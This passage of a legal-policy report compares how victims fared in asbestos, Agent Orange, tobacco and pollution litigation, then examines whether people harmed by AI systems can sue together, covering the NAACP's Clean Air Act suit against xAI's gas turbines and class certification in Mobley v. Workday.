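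Internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson leaked in 1994, and a Minnesota suit begun that year made millions of pages of industry documents public. State governments also began suing in the 1990s to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The argument that smokers had chosen to smoke was much weaker against a state, and a state was much harder to wear down in litigation than an individual smoker. The states hired private lawyers who paid the expenses and would have borne the loss if the suits had failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*.

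In November 1998, 46 states settled with tobacco companies for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years. The money went to the states, not to sick smokers. The ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* reports that states spent less than 8 per cent of the first $61 billion on anti-smoking work, and that their private lawyers were awarded $15 billion. Philip Morris earned 36 per cent more in 2005 than in 1997.

The state suits did change conduct. Teenage smoking fell steeply in Texas, which settled separately, and The Texas Lawbook attributes this to limits on marketing to young people and a price rise of more than $1.50 a pack. Smokers paid for much of the settlement through that price rise. A broader deal that failed in Congress in 1998 would have fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall fast enough, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History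 of Tobacco Product Litigation*.

Some individual smokers were eventually paid. Grady Carter, a Florida smoker, became the first to collect a judgment, in 2001. The largest group also came from Florida, where the jury in a class action called *Engle* found that cigarettes cause 20 diseases and that the companies had conspired to hide the risks. The jury awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out that award and ended the class, but let former members rely on the findings in their own suits.

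About 8,000 of those suits followed, and plaintiffs won 71 of the 105 that juries had decided by the end of 2013. Their lawyers presumably tried some of their best cases first. But individual smokers had lost to the same industry for decades, and they began winning about two-thirds of trials once they no longer had to pay to relitigate the common questions, which is roughly what the model would predict.

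| | Asbestos | Agent Orange | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first payment | At least 33 years after Borel's first exposure | 17 to 27 years after exposure | 47 years after the first suit |
| Cost to the companies | $70 billion by 2002, including legal costs | $180 million, plus legal costs | $206 billion promised to 46 states, plus other settlements and verdicts |
| Paid to injured people | $30 billion | $197 million, including interest | None from the 46-state settlement; $554 million from a separate *Engle* fund |
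| Average payment | About $41,000 per claimant | About $3,800 | About $13,000 from the *Engle* fund |

The averages leave out people who never filed a claim. A Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease sues, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The jury multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion to punish the company for the harm to all of them. Courts later cut the award by more than 99 per cent.

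### What coordinated proceedings add

Federal courts call a coordinated proceeding *multidistrict litigation*. Since 1968 a panel of judges has decided which suits to gather and which judge will handle them. The panel gathered the Agent Orange suits and, from 1991, the federal asbestos suits. The judge must return any unresolved case to its home court for trial. But gathering the cases often encourages a settlement, which Hensler (2001), in *Revisiting the Monster*, suspects may be what the parties really want.

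Coordination lets one set of document requests and witness interviews serve every case. Sharing this work for free did not strengthen the plaintiffs' case in the model, but in a coordinated proceeding the judge can appoint lead lawyers and award them a *common-benefit fee*, usually taken from what all the claimants recover. The fee gives the lead lawyers a reason to spend more than any one client's claim would justify.

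The judge may also hold *bellwether trials*, early trials of single cases that help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. These trials can mislead because, according to *Multidistrict Litigation and the Field of Dreams*, an article in the Texas Law Review, companies will overpay to settle a strong case chosen for early trial, and plaintiffs' lawyers may drop a chosen case they could have tried in good faith.

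Companies complain that coordinated proceedings attract weak claims. A law firm can add a client for little more than the filing fee and hope that a group settlement will cover the claim. Business groups often say that 30 to 40 per cent of claims are frivolous, but that figure seems to come from the Vioxx litigation alone, and it counts every unpaid claim as frivolous. Nobody has measured the share properly. The article still describes the complaint as plausible, and a federal judge who had run two such proceedings was convinced that they draw in marginal cases.

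Some asbestos defendants reportedly paid a few hundred dollars on almost every claim without looking closely at the facts. By the early 2000s, about 90 per cent of new claims were for conditions other than cancer, and most of those claimants probably had no disability yet. Many of them had filed because of legal deadlines. In most states, a worker who learned of scarring on the lungs had to sue within a year or two or risk losing the right to do so. Some courts responded by letting such workers register a claim and wait, and many states now allow a second suit if cancer develops.

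Lower costs also bring in good claims that nobody could afford to bring alone. A company can refuse to pay the bad ones, and no single trial decides every claim, as one might in a class action. Judges can require each claimant to supply basic facts and medical evidence early. Thousands of doubtful claims over silica dust collapsed within about two years of reaching one judge who did this. Defendants often ask for suits to join a coordinated proceeding, which suggests that they can tolerate the weak claims.

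Clients' lack of control over their own cases seems a more serious problem. The Second Circuit noted letters indicating that many of the original Agent Orange plaintiffs were never told that lawyers they had not chosen could settle without consulting them. RAND concluded that individual justice in asbestos litigation was "a myth". Lawyers in those cases often agreed on a flat amount per claim or a table of payments by type of illness.

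People who are not yet ill are in the weakest position. *Some Realism about Mass Torts* (Marcus, 2008) reviews a book by the law professor Richard Nagareda, who argued that lawyers will readily give up future victims' rights in exchange for a good payment to their current clients. The Supreme Court rejected two nationwide asbestos class settlements in 1997 and 1999, partly because of such conflicts of interest. Nagareda wanted to tie lawyers' fees to how future victims fare and to have government agencies adopt settlements as rules.

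Marcus replies that many people have a right to sue only in theory unless they sue as part of a group. Someone whose claim is worthless alone loses little by giving up control of it. This argument is convincing for a $30 loss but much less so for a bereaved family, who could find their own lawyer and may care more about a public trial than money.

### Bankruptcy as a way to cap claims

A company facing more claims than it can pay may file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US. The filing halts the suits against it, and the company negotiates with all its creditors together. Manville, a large asbestos manufacturer that Borel had sued when it was called Johns-Manville, filed for Chapter 11 in 1982. The AEI Journal on Government and Society traced the filing to the Borel ruling. The company's reorganisation created a trust to pay present and future victims, who could no longer sue the company.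 In 1994 Congress wrote this arrangement into law, but only for asbestos.

At least 73 companies with substantial numbers of asbestos claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, according to RAND. A trust set up in such a bankruptcy can pay people without a lawsuit and reserve money for those who fall ill later. But the asbestos reorganisations took about six years on average, and many trusts pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value.

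Solvent companies have tried to use the same process. Johnson & Johnson moved the claims that its talc had caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy in 2021. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress, and courts rejected two more attempts, the last in March 2025. But in 2025 another appeals court refused to dismiss the bankruptcy of Bestwall, which the paper manufacturer Georgia-Pacific had created to hold its asbestos claims.

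In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that, outside asbestos cases, a bankruptcy plan can't give a company's owners immunity from suits by people who haven't agreed to it. The Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue, had offered up to $6 billion in return for such immunity. A US company can still use bankruptcy to freeze the suits against it and limit what it pays.

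Canada's tobacco litigation shows how much money victims can lose through delay. In March 2019, a Quebec appeals court upheld an award of CAD 13.5 billion to smokers. *Perspective on Cancer Control* recounts that the tobacco companies obtained creditor protection, which put both the payment and the provinces' own suits on hold. Six years later, a court approved a plan that set aside about CAD 4 billion for the Quebec smokers.

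### When did the injured get paid?

The differences between these three cases suggest what to check in a suit over an AI system. But three famous cases can't establish a rule, partly because mass torts that fail early rarely become famous.

- Can claimants tie the injury to the product? Mesothelioma, a cancer, has no known cause except asbestos, whereas the veterans had illnesses that anyone might get. An AI claimant would need something like a log connecting a particular output to the injury, or a difference in outcomes too large to have another likely explanation.
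- Do the company's own records show that it knew of the danger before the harm occurred? They did for asbestos and tobacco. It also matters whether later claimants can use the records, or a settlement keeps them secret.
- Has a court or legislature removed the defence that beat earlier claimants? Strict liability did this for Borel, and the *Engle* findings did it for Florida smokers. A ruling that chatbots are products might do it for the families suing OpenAI.
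- Does someone with enough money to last for years have a stake in many of the claims? The large asbestos firms did, and so did the lawyers working for the states. The veterans' lawyers were nearly broke when they settled.
- Have claimants won at trial? Nagareda thought that companies should settle in bulk only after people with serious injuries had won repeatedly, because a settlement before then may have little to do with the strength of the claims.
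- Who receives the money, and can the company pay it? The tobacco companies paid the states in full view of the public, and sick smokers got none of it. An asbestos victim may have a perfectly good claim against a trust that pays only a small part of it.

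## What have polluted neighbourhoods won, and what does that mean for people living near data centres?

Asbestos installers handled the material that made them ill, but people who live beside a factory or power plant may not know what they are breathing. Everyone nearby breathes the same air, so no single household has much reason to pay for tests or a lawyer. The illnesses that eventually appear are often ones that people also get without being exposed to pollution.

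In the United States, people in polluted neighbourhoods are more likely than average to be poor, Black or Hispanic. A 1987 study by the United Church of Christ found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste sites better than income did. Campaigners for *environmental justice* want to end this pattern. In *Which Came First, People or Pollution?* (2015), Mohai and Saha found that waste companies had mostly chosen areas that already had more poor and minority residents, though part of the pattern could arise because poorer people move in after pollution makes an area cheap. Companies probably chose these areas partly because opposition there was weaker. In 1984 a consultancy, Cerrell Associates, advised California's waste board that everyone resents a large plant next door but that richer people are better equipped to fight it.

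### Woburn, Hinkley and Flint

Some polluted communities have won large settlements. The three best-known recent cases all concern water.

| | Woburn, Massachusetts | Hinkley, California | Flint, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Solvents in two town wells, which closed in 1979 | Chromium that a gas compressor station discharged from 1952 to 1966 | Lead and bacteria in tap water from 2014 |
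| Claimants | 8 families | About 650 residents | Tens of thousands of residents |
| First suit | 1982 | 1993 | 2015 |
| Main settlement | $8 million in 1986 | $333 million in 1996 | $626 million, which a judge approved in 2021 |
| What reached residents | About $400,000 a family | About $290,000 a person on average | Nothing by April 2024 |

In Woburn, an unusual number of children had leukaemia. The families sued several companies, including the chemical maker W.R. Grace and the food company Beatrice, which had owned a tannery. They had to prove that solvents had travelled underground from each site, had reached the wells early enough to harm the children, and could cause leukaemia. The judge took the groundwater questions first, so the jury spent 78 days hearing mostly about geology. It cleared Beatrice and found against Grace, which settled before the jurors heard any medical evidence.

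Jonathan Harr's book *A Civil Action* (1995) describes how the families' small law firm spent about $2.6 million on the case and ran up heavy debts. Its lead lawyer, Jan Schlichtmann, later filed for bankruptcy. Better evidence came in 1997, too late to help the families' case, when the state health department linked childhood leukaemia in Woburn to mothers drinking the well water while pregnant.

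The people of Hinkley could show much more easily where the pollution came from, because the only polluter, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had reported the chromium to regulators in 1987. Both sides agreed to private arbitration. After the arbitrators awarded the first 40 or so residents more than $100 million, PG&E settled with everyone. It is less clear that the chromium caused the residents' illnesses. The California Cancer Registry later found no more cancer in the area than expected, although a survey of so few people could easily miss a real effect.

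The Hinkley lawyers took 40 per cent, or $133 million, plus about $10 million in expenses. Kathleen Sharp reported in Salon in 2000 that some residents complained of a long wait for their money and had no idea how the lawyers had worked out each person's share.

In Flint, a majority-Black city, managers appointed by the state switched the water supply to a local river without treating the water to stop it corroding lead pipes. Nobody seriously disputed where the lead came from. But the main defendants were public bodies, which are usually immune from injury suits, so residents argued that officials had violated their constitutional right to bodily integrity. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed in 2019, and Michigan agreed to pay $600 million in 2020.

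Ten years after the switch, residents were still waiting for their first payment. They had to document where they had lived and what harm they had suffered, and administrators had to review tens of thousands of claims. Delay also destroyed evidence. Lead leaves the blood within months, so a blood test in 2018 could show little about a child's exposure in 2014. Divided equally and with no deductions, the $626 million settlement would come to only about $6,000 for each of the city's roughly 100,000 residents, but most of the money is reserved for people who were children at the time.

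### What can neighbours sue for?

Neighbours can sometimes sue over pollution without proving that it made them ill. The oldest such claim is *private nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with someone's use of their land, such as constant noise, smoke or vibration. Courts can award damages or order the activity to stop, but they hesitate to close a valuable plant. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement works was a nuisance to its neighbours. The works had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, and the court let it keep running if the company paid the neighbours $185,000 in permanent damages.

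A *citizen suit* enforces a pollution statute directly. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI is one, brought under the Clean Air Act. Under the Act, anyone planning to build a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year must first get a permit, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls. The NAACP alleges that xAI's turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times that threshold. To win on this point, the NAACP needs only evidence about the turbines and their permits.

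The NAACP still has to show that the plant affects its members. One member is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, worries about her lungs and wears earplugs at night. Others say they spend less time in their gardens and invite vulnerable relatives over less often. US courts accept such reasonable changes in behaviour as an injury, so people can sue before they fall ill.

For most violations, citizens must give the company and regulators 60 days' notice before suing, and they can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. The court can order the company to stop or install controls, and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost the company up to about $45 million. This happens to be close to the $30 million to $44 million in yearly health damage that a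 study publicised by the NAACP predicted from the permanent turbines xAI plans to install. Residents would receive none of the penalty, although a judge may direct up to $100,000 to local projects.

Civil rights law once looked more promising. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars recipients of federal money, including state environmental agencies, from discriminating by race. Federal regulations extended the ban to practices with racially unequal effects. In April 2001 residents of Camden, New Jersey, used those regulations to persuade a federal judge to block a cement plant.

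Five days later the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a case about Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. It held 5–4 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. They must prove intentional discrimination, which is very hard when an agency can point to cheap land or a nearby gas pipeline as its reason. An appeals court reversed the Camden ruling later that year.

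Residents can still complain to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it has been very slow to respond. In 2017 it answered a 1992 complaint about the permit for a power station near Flint, finding that the state had treated Black residents unfairly in the permit process. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. These limits probably explain why the NAACP describes the area's racial make-up in its lawsuit against xAI but sues only under the Clean Air Act.

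### How xAI's turbines came to Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in the city to train its chatbot, Grok. Residents were the first to notice gas turbines on the site, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit whose lawyers represent xAI's opponents. When SELC asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, it had none.

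In January 2025 xAI applied to run 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, so SELC obtained thermal images, which showed more than 30 in operation. In June SELC notified xAI that the NAACP intended to sue. The company then removed the turbines that its application did not cover, and the county permitted the other 15. xAI may also have removed the turbines because it was getting more power from the grid by then.

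The notice may have worked without a lawsuit. But on 16 July 2025, the day SELC appealed against the county's permit, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border. The site is less than ten miles from Boxtown, the historically Black neighbourhood that had fought the Memphis turbines. Southaven fits the environmental justice pattern less closely than Boxtown does, because about 39 per cent of its residents are Black and some of the NAACP members in the complaint own houses with a good deal of land.

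Mississippi's environmental agency took four days to reply to xAI's questions about the site. Stan reports that the agency considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. The first three arrived on 1 August, and there were 18 by October and 27 by December. According to SELC, the public first learned of the turbines in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

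In January 2026 the EPA said that even portable turbines need permits. Days later xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines. Hundreds of people attended the state's hearing in February, and SELC says nobody spoke in favour of the plan. The permit board approved it three weeks later.

The NAACP gave notice in February and sued in April, but xAI kept expanding. It added 19 turbines between late March and early May, according to internal emails described in SEJ's *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*. By June there were 57, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the turbines while the case continued.

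### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

xAI argues that the NAACP cannot sue on behalf of its members and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. It also relies on the state's exemption for mobile turbines. The NAACP answers that the turbines are not mobile because each weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

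In June the US Justice Department asked the court to end the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI, arguing that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because the data centres support military operations (Mississippi Free Press, *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*). On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it over the NAACP's objection (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

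On 30 October the judge refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She agreed that Mississippi had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but she was not bound by that view and held that the turbines were not mobile sources. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Her ruling does remove xAI's most useful argument, though the company's reliance on the regulator could still reduce any penalty, because judges must consider good faith when they set one.

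The residents have had less success with state regulators. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November the board held a two-day hearing and upheld its own decision to allow the 41 permanent turbines. Even if the NAACP wins its federal suit over the unpermitted turbines, its members could still live next to a large gas plant, though with whatever pollution controls the court ordered. Under Mississippi's rules, the later permit doesn't remove liability for earlier unlawful construction.

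Mississippi regulators have been tougher about water. SpaceXAI could be fined $6.1 million for alleged permit violations, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). That is a trivial sum for a company whose parent, SpaceX, held the largest initial public offering in history in June.

Residents seeking compensation have brought a separate class action over the noise, which they say has made them lose sleep and lowered the value of their homes. They can hear the noise and know where it comes from, so they avoid much of the difficulty the Woburn families had. But no court had yet approved the class when xAI and SpaceX asked a judge to throw out several of the claims, arguing that these rest on "flawed legal theories" and do not justify discovery, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

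The citizen suit has several advantages that most claims over AI lack. Before discovery, opponents could photograph the turbines from the air and use a public records request to obtain the company's consultants' emails to the regulator. A rejected job applicant can't observe a ranking algorithm from outside in this way. The NAACP also sues as one organisation with one set of lawyers, so the company can't exploit the gap between its budget and those of many separate plaintiffs. One of the two groups representing the NAACP is a repeat player, Earthjustice, whose *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* reports more than 70 legal matters involving data centres.

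The company also has more at stake than one power plant. If an appeals court accepted its constitutional argument, citizen suits would become much harder to bring against any polluter in the states that court covers. In 2025, the US Supreme Court declined to hear two cases that raised the argument, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, which leaves lower courts free to consider it.

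The neighbours' clearest financial gain so far has come from city politics. In August 2025, the Memphis council voted to spend 25 per cent of its tax revenue from xAI on the communities closest to the company's sites. This spending does not cover people in Southaven, which is in another state.

### Who should direct the case?

Lawyers for a large group may pursue their own idea of what the group needs. Derrick Bell, a civil rights lawyer and scholar, argued in 1976 that this had happened in lawsuits over school segregation. Many Black parents mainly wanted better schools, while the lawyers focused on integration and busing.

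*Movement lawyering* is meant to prevent this. Lawyers work as partners of the affected community, consult it before any major decision, and treat a lawsuit as one tactic alongside protest and lobbying. In a suit over solitary confinement in California, for example, prisoners helped choose the claims and negotiate the settlement, and then monitored whether the prisons complied.

This participatory approach is most common in suits for injunctions. Litwak (2026), in *A Participatory Approach to Damages Class Actions*, proposes extending it to class actions for money, whose members often learn of the case only after it has settled. Law firms would work with community groups and pay class members for time spent on the case. Judges already have to check that the lawyers and named plaintiffs represent the class adequately. Litwak wants judges to count members' participation as a sign of adequate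 representation, which would make it easier for firms that involve their clients to get a settlement approved.

This could help with some of the problems in Hinkley and Flint. Clients who took part in the negotiations would know how the lawyers were dividing the money, and a trusted local group could help people file claims. Litwak mentions a TikTok video about a Facebook privacy settlement that more than a million people watched, apparently at no cost to anyone. It is unknown how many of them filed claims.

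Payments during the case might also help poorer clients refuse a low offer. Litwak cites a law firm that lends its clients money and says defendants dislike this "because they can't starve out our clients". But professional rules in many US states still restrict such payments, and a client who depends on the firm for money may find it harder to disagree with the firm.

Movement lawyering would not have paid for Woburn's geologists, and it can't restore the claim that *Sandoval* took away. Litwak acknowledges that it makes a case more expensive to run, which is a particular problem for small firms. She also accepts that people with little at stake may not want to take part, and that some kinds of case have no movement behind them. Most rejected job applicants would be hard to organise because they don't know one another or realise they have anything in common. People living around a power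 plant may be easier to organise because they often share churches and schools as well as the noise.

Litwak's proposal for judges is riskier than her advice to lawyers, because active members may want different things from everyone else. In Memphis, some residents might accept the turbines in return for tax revenue, while others want them gone regardless of the money, and a judge can't easily tell which group speaks for the neighbourhood. People who will fall ill years later are the least likely to attend meetings, and the Supreme Court rejected the asbestos class settlements partly to protect people in that position. A court can appoint separate lawyers for them, but someone then has to pay those lawyers. Litwak is also an associate at Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiffs' firm that would benefit if courts approved settlements more readily.

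## Can people harmed by the same AI system sue together?

Rejected job applicants are hard to organise, but a class action doesn't require it. A class action would also remove the spending advantage the company has over people who sue separately, so the company has good reason to fight *certification*, the judge's decision that the claims are similar enough to proceed as one case.

### What does a judge have to find?

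Federal courts use Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to decide whether a few people can sue on behalf of a group, and most states have a similar rule. The group must be too large for everyone to join by name, and its members must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the group's, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent the other members properly.

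A class that wants damages generally has to pass two more tests. The common questions must *predominate* over the questions that differ from person to person, and a class action must be a better way to handle the dispute than the alternatives. If billing software adds an unlawful $40 fee to every account, a court can rule on the fee once and use the company's records to see who paid it. But if a chatbot gives 10,000 customers bad financial advice, the court may have to ask what each customer read and whether they acted on it.

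The Supreme Court made certification harder in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). A suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women alleged that Wal-Mart had discriminated against them in pay and promotion, which the company mostly left to local managers to decide. The Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the women needed a shared question whose answer would resolve an issue central to all their claims at once. "Did Wal-Mart discriminate?" did not qualify, because proof that one manager was biased would not show that another was.

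All nine justices agreed that the women could not avoid the predominance test by adding claims for back pay to a request for an injunction. The Court also rejected a plan to try a sample of the claims and extrapolate from the results, which Justice Antonin Scalia called "Trial by Formula". It relaxed its position on sampling in 2016, when it let workers at a pork plant rely on average times from a sample because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual suit.

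### One algorithm in place of many managers

Part of the *Wal-Mart* opinion helps people suing over software. The Court accepted that if an employer had given all its applicants a biased test, everyone the test might have disadvantaged would share a common question.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in 2026 that AI will often create this situation. If Wal-Mart had used one algorithm to decide promotions, experts could have tested it for bias, and a court could have examined once how carefully the company chose it. He points to the suits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Landlords used to keep their own records and telephone competitors to compare prices. Tenants now allege that landlords colluded by handing pricing decisions to a shared program, and the landlords reply that they were free to ignore its recommendations. If landlords often ignored the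 recommendations, the tenants' claims look less alike.

Personalisation, by contrast, can make a class harder to certify. A brokerage that replaces a leaflet with a chatbot no longer tells every customer the same thing. Language models' answers are also partly random by design, so two customers with the same savings and the same question may get different advice. These differences matter most in claims for deception, which depend on what each person was told. Wilf-Townsend warns against overstating the problem, because human advisers also told each customer something different. AI makes certification harder only where it replaces something more uniform.

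On this reasoning, people ranked by the same hiring program have a better chance of forming a class than the families suing OpenAI, whose relatives each had their own long conversations with ChatGPT. The families also need a class less, because their individual claims are large.

Software might also help courts resolve individual cases. Wilf-Townsend imagines a negligently designed cancer-screening program that missed tumours a competent program would have found. A patient suing alone would need an expert to reread the scan. In a class action, experts could establish once that a better program is a fair standard, then run every patient's scan through that program. This method works less well if several equally good programs would disagree about the same patient, and judges may be as wary of it as they are of sampling.

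Sometimes nobody can tell which members of the group were harmed. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot recommends an expensive product to 5,000 people, and an honest chatbot would have recommended it to only 4,000 of them. The brokerage wrongly steered the other 1,000, but the records don't show who they are. Wilf-Townsend suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 people and dividing them among all 5,000. If each person who was wrongly steered lost $1,000, everyone would get $200. The brokerage would pay for exactly the harm it did, but the people it steered would recover only a fifth of their loss, and the other 4,000 would be paid for a loss they never had. Rosenberg proposed the same approach for mass torts, where courts have been reluctant to adopt it.

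### How could lawmakers make grouping easier?

People's claims are more alike when the law holds the developer liable, because the developer designs and trains a system before thousands of deployers put it to different uses. In a copyright suit, for example, a claim that a company trained its model on books without permission concerns the same conduct towards every author, but a claim that the model reproduces those books may require comparing its output with each book, and perhaps examining what the user typed.

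In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a law requiring developers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. That duty would have suited class actions well, but the law as passed allowed only the state's attorney general to enforce it.

Lawmakers can also penalise the use of an unlawful tool regardless of how it affected each person. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain had used AI to assess his honesty in a video interview. Massachusetts bars employers from requiring applicants to take a lie detector test and sets damages at $500 a person. If the software counts as a lie detector, everyone who took the interview has the same claim, including anyone who got the job. Illinois's law on biometric data, such as scans of faces and fingerprints, has a similar effect.

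Wilf-Townsend concedes that such rules can go too far. A penalty for every use of a slightly biased tool could far exceed the harm. Since most ways of making decisions are somewhat biased, a company might then give up a tool that was fairer than the staff it replaced. He also accepts that class actions can give lawyers bad incentives and come only after the damage is done. Another drawback of moving liability to the developer is that the developer may have little control over a customer's settings. He compares the choice to how liability works for steel beams, where it usually falls on the manufacturer or builder, and for word processors, where it falls on whoever writes the document. A hiring program that each employer configures resembles both.

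### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest test of these ideas began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

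Mobley had not applied to work at Workday, and US employment discrimination law is mainly about employers. According to the legal blog Law and the Workplace, he therefore argued that Workday was liable as the employers' *agent*, a party that acts on their behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this claim to proceed because employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but left the claims of disparate impact.

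The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley. It later deleted the guidance it had cited, and President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement applies to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The ruling that Workday could be sued as the employers' agent also helps applicants sue together, because they can sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers. The judge in effect moved liability towards the developer without a new statute.

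**Preliminary certification.** On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action for the time being. Federal age discrimination law uses collective actions, whose members must be "similarly situated" but do not have to show that common questions predominate. Courts in California usually decide in two stages whether a case can proceed this way. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the first stage as a check on whether the allegations are plausible. Passing it only means that other people receive notice and can join.

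Lin found that the applicants had plausibly alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday objected that employers could switch the features off and that some applicants weren't qualified for the jobs. Lin answered that the collective covered only people whom the AI had assessed, and that whether the system disadvantaged people over 40 was a question common to all of them. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

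**Notice.** Finding these people was difficult. Workday's contracts restricted its access to applicants' data unless a court ordered otherwise, and the parties might have to guess ages from graduation years. The plaintiffs planned to advertise on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, X and Google, according to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a report by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. Workday was to supply a list of employers that had used its AI features, including common misspellings of their names, presumably to match what applicants would type on the form.

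According to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, people who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, when they were 40 or older, had until 7 March 2026 to respond to the notice. More than 15,000 joined the lawsuit. Nobody knows how many were eligible, but if only one million were, about 98.5 per cent did not join.

In March 2026, Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

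On 22 June she also held that Workday could be liable under California law for screening out-of-state applicants for jobs outside California, because it had allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a disability claim to proceed, which alleges that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for illness. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

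The California ruling could matter because claims under state law can form an ordinary class action, which people don't have to opt in to. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. If she agrees, the suit could cover millions of people who never saw an advertisement for it.

### What could still break up the group?

Workday opposed the proposed classes on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. At this second stage she will look at the evidence. If she dissolves the collective, each of the 15,000 will have to sue alone.

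The company's main argument follows *Wal-Mart*. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says there is no single system to put on trial because two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. The applicants sought jobs at hundreds of employers whose own recruiters chose whom to reject. Lin could address some of this by creating a separate class for each feature. Evidence that most members' applications never went through any of the features would be harder to overcome.

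Workday also argues that the applicants' evidence is weak. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and offered no opinion on causation. The applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. These points are serious, but they may be better reasons for Workday to win than for Lin to split up the group. She wrote in 2025 that if the applicants can't show a disparate impact, their claims fail together.

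The plaintiffs' lawyers may be another weakness. Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". A judge who doubts that the lawyers can represent millions of people can refuse to certify a class for that reason alone.

An appeals court could also end the federal age claim. Two other federal appeals courts, in 2016 and 2019, held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Because Lin refused an early appeal, the parties may spend years litigating a collective action before an appeals court rules that the claim has no legal basis. In a class action, by contrast, either side can ask the appeals court to review certification immediately.

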